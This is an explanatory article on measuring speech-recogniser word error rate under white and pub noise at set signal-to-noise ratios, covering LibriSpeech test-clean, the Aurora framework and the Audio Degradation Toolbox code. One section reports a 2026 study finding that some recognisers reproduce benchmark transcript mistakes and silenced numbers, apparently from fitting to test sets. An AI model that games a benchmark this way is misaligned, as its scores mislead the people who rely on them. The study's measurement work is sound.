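# Testing speech recognisers in noise: word error rate under white noise and pub noise at set signal-to-noise ratios

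## What a noise test of a speech recogniser measures

A speech recogniser, or automatic speech recognition (ASR) model, turns recorded speech into text. Dictation programs, voice assistants and automatic captions rely on one. A noise test measures how much accuracy a recogniser loses as background noise gets stronger. The tester takes clean recordings that have correct transcripts, adds noise of a known strength, runs the recogniser on them and counts the wrong words. OpenAI's 2022 paper on its recogniser Whisper includes a well-known recent test that used a steady hiss and the sound of a crowded pub.

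Recognisers make few mistakes on easy speech. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, lists error rates of about 1.4% for clean audiobook readings and 25.5% for dinner parties in real homes. Noise explains part of that gap, but the two figures don't show how much, because the dinner recordings differ in other ways too. The guests chat instead of reading aloud, four of them share the conversation, and the microphones are at a distance. A noise test keeps the speakers, sentences and microphone the same and changes only the noise.

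### Word error rate

The usual measure of a recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with the correct transcript, known as the reference, and finds the smallest number of word changes that would account for the difference. A change can be a substitution (a wrong word in place of the right one), a deletion (a missing word) or an insertion (an extra word). With S, D and I for the three counts and N for the number of words in the reference,

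WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "please close the back door before dinner" and the recogniser returns "please do close the door before thinner".

| Reference | please | – | close | the | back | door | before | dinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | please | do | close | the | – | door | before | thinner |
| Error | | I | | | D | | | S |

That makes three errors against seven reference words, so the WER is 3/7, or 42.9%. Jurafsky and Martin give a worse example from a telephone call, with six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion against 13 reference words, for a WER of 76.9%.

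WER can also exceed 100%, because N counts only the words in the reference, while the recogniser can insert any number of extra words. If the speaker says "close the door" and the output is "he chose to go there before", there are three substitutions and three insertions over three reference words, which gives a WER of 200%. An empty transcript would have three deletions and a WER of exactly 100%. In very heavy noise, a recogniser that outputs nothing can therefore score better than one that outputs wrong guesses. A WER above 100% always means that the output contains more words than the speaker said.

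People do not usually achieve a WER of zero. *ASR Metrics*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the same formula and reports a WER of 10.3% for the human-made closed captions in one collection. The formula gives every word the same weight. Jurafsky and Martin note that researchers would generally like "Tuesday" to count for more than "of", but have struggled to agree on a replacement that works for every use.

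### Power, decibels and signal-to-noise ratio

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that trace the sound wave, often with 16,000 samples for each second of speech. The power of a recording is the average of its squared samples, so doubling every sample multiplies the power by four.

A decibel (dB) expresses the ratio between two powers on a logarithmic scale: take the base-10 logarithm of the ratio and multiply by ten. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) applies this to speech and noise:

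SNR in dB = 10 × log₁₀ (speech power / noise power)

If the speech has a power of 0.02 and the noise has a power of 0.001, the ratio is 20 and the SNR is about 13 dB. Every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power, and 3 dB is roughly a factor of two. A lower SNR means a noisier recording, and below 0 dB the noise has more power than the speech. Turning up the volume of the finished recording doesn't change the SNR, because it raises the speech and the noise by the same factor.

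| SNR | Speech power to noise power | Roughly what a listener hears |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 10,000 to 1 | Speech that seems clean; the noise is hard to notice |
| 30 dB | 1,000 to 1 | A faint background in the pauses |
| 20 dB | 100 to 1 | An obvious background, with speech still effortless to follow |
| 10 dB | 10 to 1 | A noisy recording in which the words remain clear |
| 5 dB | 3.2 to 1 | Speech that takes some attention |
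| 0 dB | 1 to 1 | Speech and noise equally strong; following takes concentration |
| −5 dB | 1 to 3.2 | Noise on top, with words dropping out |
| −10 dB | 1 to 10 | Mostly noise, with perhaps a stray word |

The descriptions in the last column are approximate, because a hiss and a room full of voices at the same SNR do not sound equally intrusive. Readers can hear the difference in UT Dallas' *NOIZEUS*, a downloadable collection of noisy speech at 0, 5, 10 and 15 dB in street, airport and train-station noise.

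An SNR is also an average. Speech varies between loud vowels, weak consonants and silence, so in a recording at 10 dB some sounds are much louder than the noise and others are quieter than it. This is one reason a recogniser can miss a few words at an SNR that seems high.

### The test in five steps

1. Choose clean speech with a reliable transcript. Any noise already in the recordings will add to the noise that the tester puts in, so the originals need to be quiet.
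2. Choose a noise. A computer can generate one, such as white noise, which LDC's *Noisy TIMIT Speech* compares to white light because it contains all audible frequencies. The alternative is a recording of a real place.
3. Mix the two at each SNR on a list, for example every 5 dB from 20 dB down to −5 dB.
4. Run the recogniser on every noisy version, and on the clean originals as well.
5. Score each set of transcripts against the reference, which gives one WER per SNR.

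In the third step, the computer adds each sample of noise to the matching sample of speech. Engineers call this additive noise, and subtracting it again would recover the original speech. To reach a given SNR, the tester multiplies the noise by a constant before adding it. Hirsch's *Experimental Framework for the Performance Evaluation of Speech Recognition Front-ends* (2001) describes the usual method, in which the speech keeps its original level and a program cuts a random stretch of noise as long as the utterance, scales it and adds it.

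The clean run in the fourth step supplies the baseline. In *Speech Robust Bench*, Shah, Solans and colleagues (2025) subtract the clean WER from the noisy WER and call the result WER degradation. A recogniser whose WER rises from 2% to 12% has a degradation of 10 percentage points. Without the subtraction, a tester could mistake a recogniser that is mediocre with or without noise for one that is sensitive to noise.

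Plotting WER against SNR gives a degradation curve for one recogniser and one noise. *Evaluation of the SPLICE Algorithm on the Aurora2 Database* (Droppo, Deng and Acero, 2001) provides an early example. The three Microsoft researchers tested a recogniser on strings of spoken digits. It had trained only on clean speech, and a method called SPLICE reduced the noise in its input. They reported the percentage of words right; subtracting from 100 gives these error rates.

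| SNR | Subway noise | Babble (a crowd talking) | Restaurant noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 20 dB | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 15 dB | 3.5% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 10 dB | 6.8% | 6.1% | 7.1% |
| 5 dB | 13.1% | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 0 dB | 30.5% | 50.8% | 49.1% |
| −5 dB | 62.7% | 83.0% | 88.4% |

The system is about 25 years old and had only digits to recognise, so its absolute error rates are no guide to current recognisers. The way the WER changes with noise level is more informative. As the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 20 to 10 dB, the WER rises by only about five points in each noise. From 10 to 0 dB, it rises by 24 points in subway noise and by more than 40 in the two noises made of voices. The WER at 10 dB is similar in all three noises, so a tester who stopped there would have concluded that the type of noise hardly matters.

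Droppo and colleagues also gave a mean for each noise over the five levels from 20 to 0 dB, which works out at a WER of 11.2% for subway noise and about 16% for both babble and restaurant noise. These averages rank the noises correctly but don't show that almost all of the difference lies at 5 dB and below.

The curve also depends on the training data. When the same researchers used a recogniser trained on a mixture of clean and noisy speech, the WER at 0 dB fell from 30.5% to 20.6% in subway noise, but only from 49.1% to 46.5% in restaurant noise. The training mixture had included subway noise but no restaurant noise. A flat curve may therefore mean that a recogniser works well in noise generally, or only that it was trained on the type of noise used in the test.

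### Why testers add noise to clean speech

When a recogniser is tested on recordings collected in noisy places, it is hard to work out what caused its errors, though such a test would be simpler and seem more realistic. Shah and colleagues give the example of Common Voice, a large collection that volunteers record at home on their own equipment. Its recordings contain hiss from cheap microphones, background sounds and the mispronunciations of non-native speakers, in unknown amounts and often together. If a recogniser does badly on Common Voice, its developers learn little from the score about what to fix.

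Adding noise to a recording by computer keeps the speaker, sentence and microphone the same at every SNR, so only the noise can have raised the WER from one level to the next. The tester can also run two recognisers on exactly the same noisy files, which is hard to arrange with live speakers in a real pub. No new transcripts are needed, since the words have not changed.

According to the same paper, natural recordings do have an advantage, because they may accurately reflect average performance in actual use. They contain the mixture of accents, rooms, microphones and interruptions found in that use, nearly all of which a noise test leaves out. Someone who wants to know how many errors to expect in the minutes of a weekly meeting would do better to transcribe a few such meetings by hand and score the recogniser on those. A degradation curve cannot supply that number, because it is measured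 on unusually good speech degraded only by added noise.

How much that limitation matters depends on the system. In *The Audio Degradation Toolbox and Its Application to Robustness Evaluation*, Mauch and Ewert (2013) tested an online service that identifies songs. It recognised 80 of 100 songs with added noise at 10 dB, but none after a simulation of a live recording in a large hall, which combined the hall's echoes with only light noise. The service was built to match exact recordings, so a speech recogniser may not fail in the same way. Testers still have to check echoes and poor microphones separately, because good results with added noise don't show how well a recogniser handles either.

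### The Aurora framework

Controlled tests of this kind go back at least to the early 1990s, when Steeneken (1993) described NOISEX-92, an experiment on artificially noisy speech with a small digit-recognition task and a fairly wide range of noises. The design that spread was the Aurora framework, which Günter Hirsch and David Pearce presented at a workshop in Paris in September 2000. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, was working on phones that would extract the useful features of speech and send only those to a server for recognition, and it needed a common way to compare the competing proposals. The Aurora 2 test added eight everyday noises to recorded digit strings at fixed SNRs from 20 dB down to −5 dB, and used some of the noises only for testing. ISLRN's *AURORA Project Database 2.0* invited speech researchers in general to use the data to compare noise-robust recognisers.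 In 2001 Hirsch applied the method to sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* with a 5,000-word vocabulary. That version drew each SNR at random between 5 and 15 dB, so it gave one score per noise, at an average of 10 dB, instead of a full curve. NII's *IPSJ SIG-SLP Speech Recognition Evaluation Environment* lists AURORA-2J, for which Japanese researchers recorded the same digit strings in their own language. ISLRN's *AURORA-5* (2014) describes a later version that added hands-free speech in noisy rooms and transmission over mobile networks, because the first three Aurora experiments had concentrated on additive noise and telephone filtering. Recent tests, including Whisper's, keep the fixed SNRs and the added noise but replace the digits with much richer speech.

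## Choosing the clean speech

A noise test can only show damage to words that the recogniser gets right in quiet. If the recogniser already misses a quarter of the words because the speakers mumble or interrupt each other, the test cannot show how noise affects those words. Testers therefore usually start from read speech, on which recognisers make very few mistakes.

When speakers read aloud, the text they read also serves as the transcript, so nobody has to decide afterwards how to write down a half-finished word. One person speaks at a time, usually close to a microphone in a quiet room, which leaves few causes of error besides the added noise.

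A tester can check a new set-up against published scores before adding any noise. A clean WER far from the published one suggests a mistake in the settings or the scoring. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) describes a public ranking of recognisers by their WER on shared datasets. For LibriSpeech test-clean, the usual choice, LLM Reference's *LibriSpeech WER* listed scores between 1.1% and 1.4% in November 2026, or about one error in every 70 to 90 words.

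### LibriSpeech test-clean

LibriSpeech is a collection of about 1,000 hours of English audiobooks. Panayotov, Chen and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Librispeech* for training and testing speech recognisers and made it free to download. The recordings come from LibriVox, whose volunteers read out-of-copyright books, and the transcripts come from the same books' texts at Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Software matched the text to the audio and cut the chapters into short utterances. In the test sets, the cuts fall only at pauses between sentences, according to Vassil Panayotov's 2014 README file, hosted by Hugging Face.

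Test-clean is a small part of LibriSpeech. *FT-Boosted SV* (2025) gives its size as 5.4 hours and 2,620 utterances from 40 speakers, so the average utterance lasts a little over seven seconds. Söhler, Irigoyen and Kirkedal (2025) report in *Quantizing Whisper* that 20 of the speakers are women and 20 are men, with about eight minutes of speech each. None of them appears elsewhere in LibriSpeech, so their voices are new to a recogniser trained only on its training sets.

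LibriVox's readers are volunteers and the quality of their recordings varies, although Shah and colleagues describe them as professional. *The INTERSPEECH 2020 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge* (2020) reports that some LibriVox recordings were excellent, made with good microphones in silent rooms, while many others had distortion, background noise and echoes.

### What "clean" means

LibriSpeech speakers are labelled "clean" based on how accurately a recogniser transcribed them, not on a measurement of noise. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for librispeech_asr* repeats the developers' account of how they assigned the label. They trained a recogniser on readings from the *Wall Street Journal*, ran it on the LibriSpeech audio and compared its output with the book texts. They then ranked the speakers by WER and split the ranking roughly in the middle, labelling those with lower error rates "clean"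 and the rest "other".

According to Söhler and colleagues, the test-clean speakers are a random draw from the clean half, and the speakers in the harder set, test-other, come from the third quarter of the ranking. Neither set therefore includes speakers from the quarter with the highest error rates.

A low error rate can have several causes. The clean half may include a reader with a standard American accent and a hissing microphone, and a reader with a Scottish accent may have landed in the other half despite recording in a silent room. Panayotov wrote in the README that the clean subsets were "supposedly" cleaner, at least on average, and that the classification came from "very crude automated means". Later users sometimes read more into the labels. *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology* (2025), for example, describes test-other as harder because of lower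 speech quality and background noise. That may be partly true, but a ranking by error rate can't establish it.

The split still predicts difficulty. Söhler and colleagues measured a WER of 3.48% on test-clean and 11.88% on test-other with the Small version of Whisper, a much newer recogniser. Test-clean is therefore a good source of easy speech. But the gap between the two sets does not measure how well a recogniser copes with noise, because accent and reading style also contribute to it. Results on test-clean are also weak evidence of how noise affects speakers with less familiar accents, since the ranking probably put many of them in the other half.

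### Noise already in the recordings

Zen, Dang and colleagues (2019), in *LibriTTS*, found a good deal of noise in the "clean" half of LibriSpeech. To turn LibriSpeech's source material into a corpus for speech synthesis, they estimated the SNR of each sentence and dropped those in the clean subsets below 20 dB. In the largest clean training subset, this removed about 25% of the original sentences. They had already discarded many others, mostly because the audio and text didn't match, and 65,718 of the 182,218 that remained (36%) failed the noise check.

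In *Voices Obscured in Complex Environmental Settings (VOICES) corpus*, Richey, Barrios and colleagues (2018) report a more reassuring average SNR of 41.7 dB, measured on 15 hours of speech from 300 speakers in the clean subsets. The two results can both be right, because a set with that average can still contain a minority of noisy recordings, and the teams used different software. Neither figure is for test-clean alone.

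Leftover noise matters most at the mild end of the scale. Suppose that a recording already has an SNR of 30 dB and the tester adds noise at a nominal 40 dB. If the speech has a power of 1, the leftover noise has a power of 0.001 and the added noise has a power of 0.0001. The powers of two unrelated noises add up, so the total is 0.0011 and the true SNR is

10 × log₁₀ (1 / 0.0011) = 29.6 dB

This recording would be plotted at 40 dB on the degradation curve, but its true SNR is more than 10 dB lower. The added noise has lowered the SNR by only 0.4 dB, which a listener would not notice. The same calculation gives the true SNR for other cases.

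| Nominal SNR | Recording that starts at 20 dB | Recording that starts at 30 dB | Recording that starts at 41.7 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 20.0 dB | 29.6 dB | 37.8 dB |
| 30 dB | 19.6 dB | 27.0 dB | 29.7 dB |
| 20 dB | 17.0 dB | 19.6 dB | 20.0 dB |
| 10 dB | 9.6 dB | 10.0 dB | 10.0 dB |
| 0 dB | 0.0 dB | 0.0 dB | 0.0 dB |

At signal-to-noise ratios of 10 dB and below, noise already in the clean recordings makes almost no difference. Between 40 and 20 dB, a flat word error rate curve may mean that the recogniser tolerates mild noise, or only that the added noise barely changed some of the recordings.

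Testers can screen the recordings before adding noise. *Differentiable Consistency Constraints for Improved Deep Speech Enhancement* (2018) filtered LibriSpeech by estimated SNR before mixing in noise. The organisers of the noise suppression challenge asked listeners to rate LibriVox chapters and kept the top quarter. A score on selected parts of test-clean isn't comparable with published scores, so a tester can run the recogniser on the full set and also report a separate score for the quieter recordings.

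SNR estimates can be wrong. In a finished recording the speech and the noise are already mixed, so software has to infer how much of each there is. One method compares the loudest moments with the quietest, assuming that the pauses contain only room noise. *Neyshekar* (2026), a corpus of Persian sentences that contributors read aloud on their own devices, shows how this assumption can fail. In 67% of its 62,279 clips, the recording equipment or its software had reduced the pauses to almost complete silence. The method gives those clips a very high SNR, however much noise there is during the speech.

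### Familiar recordings and predictable books

Recognisers trained on LibriSpeech have an advantage on test-clean. For its companion set, dev-clean, Richey and colleagues quote a WER of 4.9% for a recogniser trained on LibriSpeech and 7.8% for one trained on the *Wall Street Journal* readings. LibriSpeech's greater size may explain part of that gap, but training on audiobooks also fits a recogniser to their vocabulary, reading style and typical microphones.

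A recogniser trained on LibriSpeech may lead at 40 dB mainly because the speech is familiar, then lose its lead as the noise grows. Subtracting the clean WER removes its advantage in quiet, but not any advantage that familiarity gives it in noise. Choosing a recogniser whose developers left LibriSpeech out of the training data is not enough, because it may still have been trained on other LibriVox audio. *Libri-light* (2020) offers more than 60,000 hours of it.

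The books pose a separate problem because their sentences are easy to predict. The example utterance on Hugging Face's dataset card is "A man said to the universe sir I exist", from a poem that Stephen Crane published in 1899. If noise covers the word "universe", a recogniser whose training included the poem may fill it in, and the scoring program will count it as correct. Even with an unfamiliar book, grammar and subject matter narrow down what a missing word could be. People fill gaps in the same way, and a useful recogniser should too, but the resulting curve will underestimate errors on names, addresses and order numbers, where the surrounding words give little help.

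### A 2026 study of benchmark fitting

Developers may also have fitted their recognisers to the public test sets, deliberately or not. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (August 2026), Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues looked for signs of this in 11 widely used open recognisers. They worked mainly with VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament speeches, and ran some of the tests on LibriSpeech too. They found places where the audio does not justify the reference transcript, then checked whether a recogniser produced the reference wording anyway. For comparison, they collected Parliament speeches from June 2026 and recordings by 14 LibriVox readers whose first recordings appeared after the training data of all 11 recognisers ended.

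In one test reported in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird silenced a spoken number and checked whether the recogniser still wrote it. They chose numbers because the rest of a sentence seldom reveals them, and they silenced every mention of the number in the clip, with a margin of 120 milliseconds. Some of the strongest performers on LibriSpeech still wrote roughly 30–40% of the missing numbers in that dataset, with the highest rates at about 40%. Several recognisers had lower rates on the new readers.

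Some of those answers could be good guesses from context, so the 40% doesn't measure familiarity alone. To test this, the researchers used a speech synthesiser to read the same sentences in other voices. On VoxPopuli, Cohere-Transcribe and Canary-Qwen recovered significantly more silenced numbers from the original recordings than from synthesised versions imitating the new Parliament speakers. Context alone can't explain the difference, because the sentences were identical.

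Another probe used the spellings "any one" and "anyone", which sound the same and both appear in LibriSpeech transcripts. Eight of the 11 recognisers matched the transcript's spelling more often than expected by chance.

The researchers also tested whether recognisers reproduced the many mistakes in VoxPopuli's transcripts. A panel of four recognisers flagged 1,113 places where the audio contradicted the transcript. Human corrections of a sample included 93% of the places flagged in it. The six recognisers with the lowest WER on VoxPopuli reproduced between 18% and 30% of these mistakes. The other five reproduced 10% or less, and Whisper Large-v3 only about 2%. A good score on VoxPopuli therefore depends partly on repeating the mistakes in its transcripts.

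They then repeated this last probe with white noise at 10 dB, which had little effect on overall WER, and separately with the echoes of a real room. With noise, the share of mistakes reproduced fell from 22% to 3% for Canary-Qwen, from 17% to 4% for Parakeet and from 20% to 7% for Higgs-Audio. Cohere-Transcribe stayed at 29% in noise and fell only to 26% with echoes, and Granite-Speech and Phi-4-Multimodal also kept reproducing the mistakes in both conditions. The published figures for these reruns are for VoxPopuli, so they don't show how noise changes the recognisers' behaviour on LibriSpeech.

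The flagged mistakes cover about 3% of VoxPopuli's words. When Canary-Qwen stops reproducing most of them, its measured WER should rise by about 0.6 percentage points, even though it is transcribing those words more faithfully. A tester reading the degradation curve would mistake that rise for damage from noise. Reproducing the mistakes lowers Cohere-Transcribe's WER by about the same amount with and without noise, so subtracting the clean WER removes most of that effect.

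A shift of about half a point hardly matters at 0 dB, where noise can add tens of points, but it is larger than the gap between two recognisers with clean scores of 1.1% and 1.4%. Small differences in mild noise are therefore weak evidence that one recogniser handles noise better than another.

Lebryk and colleagues do not know how the recognisers acquired this behaviour. Possible explanations include leaked test data, memorisation and developers choosing whichever version of a model scores best on the benchmark. In the public version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training data, but the recognisers did not reproduce more mistakes for those speakers than for the others.

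### Other sources of clean speech

The best alternative to test-clean depends on what the tester wants to find out.

| Speech | Better choice when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| TED-LIUM 3 (recorded TED talks) | Some of the recognisers trained on audiobooks | The licence forbids sharing altered copies |
| Multilingual LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | The test is in another language, such as Spanish | It also uses LibriVox volunteers |
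| VCTK (sentences read in a studio) | The test concentrates on mild noise | It is public, so developers may have trained on it |
| Common Voice (volunteers on their own devices) | Accents and ordinary microphones matter most | It contains unknown amounts of noise |
| Newly recorded sentences | Recent recognisers may have fitted the public sets | There are no published scores to compare with |

Shah and colleagues used TED-LIUM alongside test-clean because the talks may offer a wider range of words and sounds than LibriSpeech. Because of the licence, they could publish their noisy versions of LibriSpeech but not those of TED-LIUM, so other laboratories have to recreate the noisy talks from the released code.

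They used Common Voice only to test accents, kept only clips with a high automatic quality score, and added no noise. Adding none was sensible, because the noise already in the clips would make the nominal SNRs unreliable. Some versions of Common Voice also lack speaker information. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026) uses a 2017 test set of 3,995 clips that doesn't identify the speakers, so a tester could not check whether a few people dominate the results. The same study uses 41.5 hours of VCTK from 109 speakers with a range of accents, which makes VCTK a useful compromise for a tester who wants varied voices with little background noise.

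New recordings give the best protection against benchmark fitting. In May 2026, Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* announced private test sets from two data companies, Appen and DataoceanAI. The read speech comes in six sets of about one to two and a half hours each, in Australian, British, Canadian, Indian and American English. Hugging Face keeps the audio private so that developers can't tune their systems to it, though it acknowledges that training on similar data from the same companies could still help. Outside testers can't download the recordings to add noise, so they would have to make their own.

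Recording an hour or two of speech is realistic and doesn't require a studio. In the *Neyshekar* clips whose pauses still contained some room noise, the median estimated SNR was 49.8 dB. But the lowest estimate was 16.3 dB, and 3.4% of all the clips had moments too loud for the recorder, so somebody has to check every recording. Contributors should turn off any noise suppression on their devices and read newly written sentences, which can't have been in any recogniser's training data. The tester can then add the same noises to test-clean and to the new recordings. If one recogniser beats another in noise on test-clean but not on the new recordings, prior exposure to LibriSpeech is a likely reason.

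## Choosing the noise: white noise, pub noise and the Audio Degradation Toolbox

Two noises at the same SNR can cause very different numbers of errors. In the digit tests by Droppo and colleagues, at 0 dB, restaurant noise caused far more errors than subway noise. The tester therefore has to choose which noises to plot degradation curves for. OpenAI's Whisper test used computer-generated white noise and recorded pub noise, both from the Audio Degradation Toolbox (ADT).

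### The Audio Degradation Toolbox

Matthias Mauch and Sebastian Ewert of Queen Mary University of London published the Audio Degradation Toolbox (ADT) in 2013 as free code for Matlab, a commercial programming environment. They made it for music software, such as programs that identify songs, follow the beat or name the chords. These programs have to work with audio from phone microphones, radio broadcasts and worn records, but developers usually tested them on clean audio. Mauch and Ewert observed that speech researchers did test for robustness, though often only by adding noise or filtering the sound.

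The toolbox has 14 degradation units, functions that each damage a recording in one way. One adds artificial noise and another adds a recorded sound. Others cut off the loudest peaks, compress the audio to MP3, remove low or high frequencies, change the speed, or imitate the echoes of a room. A user can chain several units to imitate a real situation. The chain for a smartphone recording filters the sound through a phone microphone's measured response, reduces the difference between loud and quiet passages, clips 3% of the samples and adds random noise.

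Mauch and Ewert used these chains to compare two chord detectors, Chordino and HPA, on 180 Beatles songs. A song's score is the proportion of the song where the detector's chord matches a human annotation. The table gives the median score.

| Version of the songs | Chordino | HPA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Simulated live recording in a large hall | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Simulated playback through a phone speaker | 0.67 | 0.36 |

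HPA did better than Chordino on the original songs and much worse on the phone playback. The phone chain removed most of the sound below about 500 Hz, as a small speaker does, and added light noise. To find out whether the missing bass was responsible, Mauch and Ewert ran the detectors again with only a filter that removed low frequencies. HPA kept its lead when the filter's cutoff was 50 Hz, but its median fell to 0.60 at 200 Hz, 0.29 at 400 Hz and 0.05 at 800 Hz, while Chordino's never fell below 0.73. This identified the missing bass as the cause of HPA's poor results on the phone playback.

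This is good evidence that damaging the audio can reverse a ranking made on clean audio. But the systems were chord detectors and a filter caused the reversal, so the result can't establish how often added noise reverses the ranking of two speech recognisers. The toolbox includes the pub recording, but none of the paper's experiments used it, and the paper offers no evidence that it is typical of pubs or predicts performance in them.

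### White noise in the code

Ewert's (2013) function *degradationUnit_addNoise.m* makes white noise by drawing a random number uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5 for each sample of the recording. It passes these numbers on unchanged for scaling and mixing. Because the numbers are independent of each other, bands of equal width in hertz have the same power on average.

Many other programs draw the numbers from a bell curve instead. The noise then has occasional higher peaks but the same spectrum, and the difference should matter little to a recogniser. Recognisers typically analyse sound in windows of about 25 milliseconds, or 400 samples at the usual 16,000 samples per second, and sums of that many random numbers have nearly the same distribution with either method.

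The same function can filter the noise to give it a "colour". Pink noise loses 3 dB with each octave (each doubling of frequency), so every octave has equal power, and it sounds deeper and softer than white noise. Brown noise loses 6 dB per octave. Blue noise gains 3 dB per octave, and violet noise gains 6 dB. If the user doesn't choose a colour, the function adds pink noise at 20 dB, so a tester who forgets this setting could label pink-noise results as white noise.

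White noise also depends on the sampling rate. A recording with 16,000 samples per second can contain frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, and one with 44,100 can contain frequencies up to 22,050 Hz. Suppose that a tester adds white noise to a recording at the higher rate and then converts it to 16,000 samples per second for the recogniser. The conversion removes everything above 8,000 Hz, which is nearly two thirds of the noise but hardly any of the speech. The SNR rises by

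10 × log₁₀ (22,050 / 8,000) = 4.4 dB

A test labelled 0 dB would really be at about 4.4 dB. Converting the speech before adding the noise fixes this.

### The pub recording

The ADT's pub noise, called "PubEnvironment1" in the code, is a single file, restaurant08.wav. It comes from a 2012 dataset of acoustic scenes from the same university, according to a readme file in the first public version of the code, uploaded by matthiasm (2013), presumably Mauch. The licence allows anyone to reuse the recording with credit, so testers can share their noisy files if the speech licence also permits it.

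The dataset was part of a competition in which programs had to recognise a place from its sound. Giannoulis, Benetos and colleagues, in *IEEE AASP Challenge on Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events*, list restaurants, buses, parks and supermarkets among the scene types, but no pubs. According to the Centre for Digital Music's *dcase2013sc* (2013), researchers made each 30-second recording with a pair of microphones in London in late 2012. The "pub noise" in an ADT test is therefore a 30-second recording of one London restaurant, assuming that the toolbox contains the whole recording.

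The function *degradationUnit_addSound.m* (Ewert, 2013) mixes this file with the speech. It converts the noise to the sampling rate of the speech and matches its length to the utterance, always starting from the first sample of the noise. If the utterance is longer than the noise, the noise repeats.

All 2,620 utterances in LibriSpeech test-clean therefore get the same opening seconds of noise. An average utterance lasts about 7.4 seconds and uses only the first quarter of the recording. A fork dropped two seconds in affects every utterance at the two-second mark, while a loud laugh near the end affects only the few utterances that last that long. Hirsch's method avoids this by cutting a random stretch of noise for each utterance.

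In the August 2013 version, the repetition could fail because the program measured the length of the noise before converting its sampling rate. If the conversion shortened the file, the program could try to read past the end instead of starting again. In October 2013, matthiasm (2013) corrected this by moving the measurement to after the conversion, but kept the fixed starting point. The latest revision in the repository, made by Ewert (2014) in January, adds two degradation units and leaves both noise functions unchanged. The accompanying demonstration script, *demo_degradationUnits.m*, still uses PubEnvironment1.

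Anyone running the code should also check a few settings:

- **The default sound.** Unless the user asks for the pub, the function adds the crackle of an old vinyl record.
- **The default SNR.** The comments in the August 2013 file give it as 10 dB, but the code sets it to 0 dB. The toolbox's own examples use other values, with 10 dB in the demonstration script and 15 dB in a pub preset that appears in a revision by matthiasm (2013).
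- **The number of channels.** The original dataset is in stereo and LibriSpeech is in mono. The function stops with an error if the noise has two channels and the speech has one, so a tester with a stereo copy has to pick one channel. Averaging the two is riskier, because sounds that reach the microphones at slightly different times can partly cancel out.
- **The version of Matlab.** Queen Mary University of London's *Audio Degradation Toolbox*, the project's web page, lists tests with versions from 2011 and 2013. The code opens audio files with a command, wavread, that Matlab has since removed.

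Given these complications, it may be easier to take only the noise recording from the toolbox and mix it with the speech in another programming language. The test report should name the file, the channel and the rule for choosing the starting point, because "ADT pub noise" alone doesn't specify them.

### Why the two noises do different harm

White noise and pub noise spread their power differently across frequencies. In audio with 16,000 samples per second, white noise has half of its power above 4,000 Hz and only an eighth below 1,000 Hz. Most of the power in speech comes from vowels and lies below 1,000 Hz.

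The table shows how the SNR within each frequency band depends on the type of noise when the overall SNR is 10 dB. It assumes that 93% of the speech power is below 1,000 Hz, 4% is between 1,000 and 2,000 Hz, 2% is between 2,000 and 4,000 Hz, and 1% is above 4,000 Hz. These round numbers are close to typical measurements of speech. Speech-shaped noise is random noise filtered to have the same average spectrum as speech. The pink noise is assumed to start at 62.5 Hz, which gives seven octaves of equal power.

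| Frequency band | White noise | Pink noise | Speech-shaped noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 Hz | 18.7 dB | 12.1 dB | 10 dB |
| 1,000–2,000 Hz | 5.1 dB | 4.5 dB | 10 dB |
| 2,000–4,000 Hz | −1.0 dB | 1.5 dB | 10 dB |
| 4,000–8,000 Hz | −7.0 dB | −1.5 dB | 10 dB |

All three mixtures have the same overall SNR. In the white noise mixture, the low frequencies are almost clean, but above 2,000 Hz the noise is stronger than the speech. Many consonants depend on those high frequencies. Much of the power of an "s" is above 4,000 Hz, and "f" and "th" are weak sounds spread over a wide range. White noise therefore tends to make words such as "sin", "fin" and "thin" harder to tell apart, although the vowel remains clear.

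The figure for each band is an average over whole recordings, and an "s" is much stronger at high frequencies than the average suggests, so some of it will still be stronger than the noise at 10 dB. Listeners and recognisers can also manage without much of the upper range. Traditional telephone lines carried almost nothing above 3,400 Hz, and people still understood each other, although they often had to spell out names. It is therefore unsurprising that white noise at 10 dB had little effect on overall WER when Lebryk and colleagues added it to parliamentary speeches. At 0 dB, every figure in the table falls by 10 dB. White noise is then about 5 dB stronger than the speech between 1,000 and 2,000 Hz, where many vowels differ, so errors should rise quickly.

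Pub noise consists largely of voices, so its spectrum is much closer to that of speech than white noise's is. The last column of the table is a rough guide to the spectrum of pub noise, though cutlery and chairs add high frequencies and a room can boost the low ones. At the same overall SNR, chatter masks more of the low frequencies of speech than white noise does, and less of the high ones.

Chatter also varies in strength from moment to moment, while white noise is steady. Suppose a pub is loud half the time, with a noise power of 1.9, and quiet the other half, with a power of 0.1, so that the average is 1. If the speech also has a power of 1, the overall SNR is 0 dB, but the SNR at any moment is either −2.8 dB or 10 dB. A recogniser can pick up whole words in the quiet moments and use them to guess the rest. But a burst of laughter can drown out a word that steady noise would have left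 intact. As more people talk at once, their pauses overlap less and the noise becomes steadier.

Finally, chatter contains pieces of real words. Hearing researchers distinguish two ways background sound can interfere with speech. Energetic masking happens when noise is strong enough to make speech undetectable in the same frequency band at the same time. Informational masking is the remaining interference, where the listener can detect the speech sounds but has trouble separating them from similar background sounds or working out which voice to follow. White noise causes almost entirely energetic masking, while pub noise causes both. A single voice at the next table can cause strong informational masking even at low power, because its words are easy to make out.

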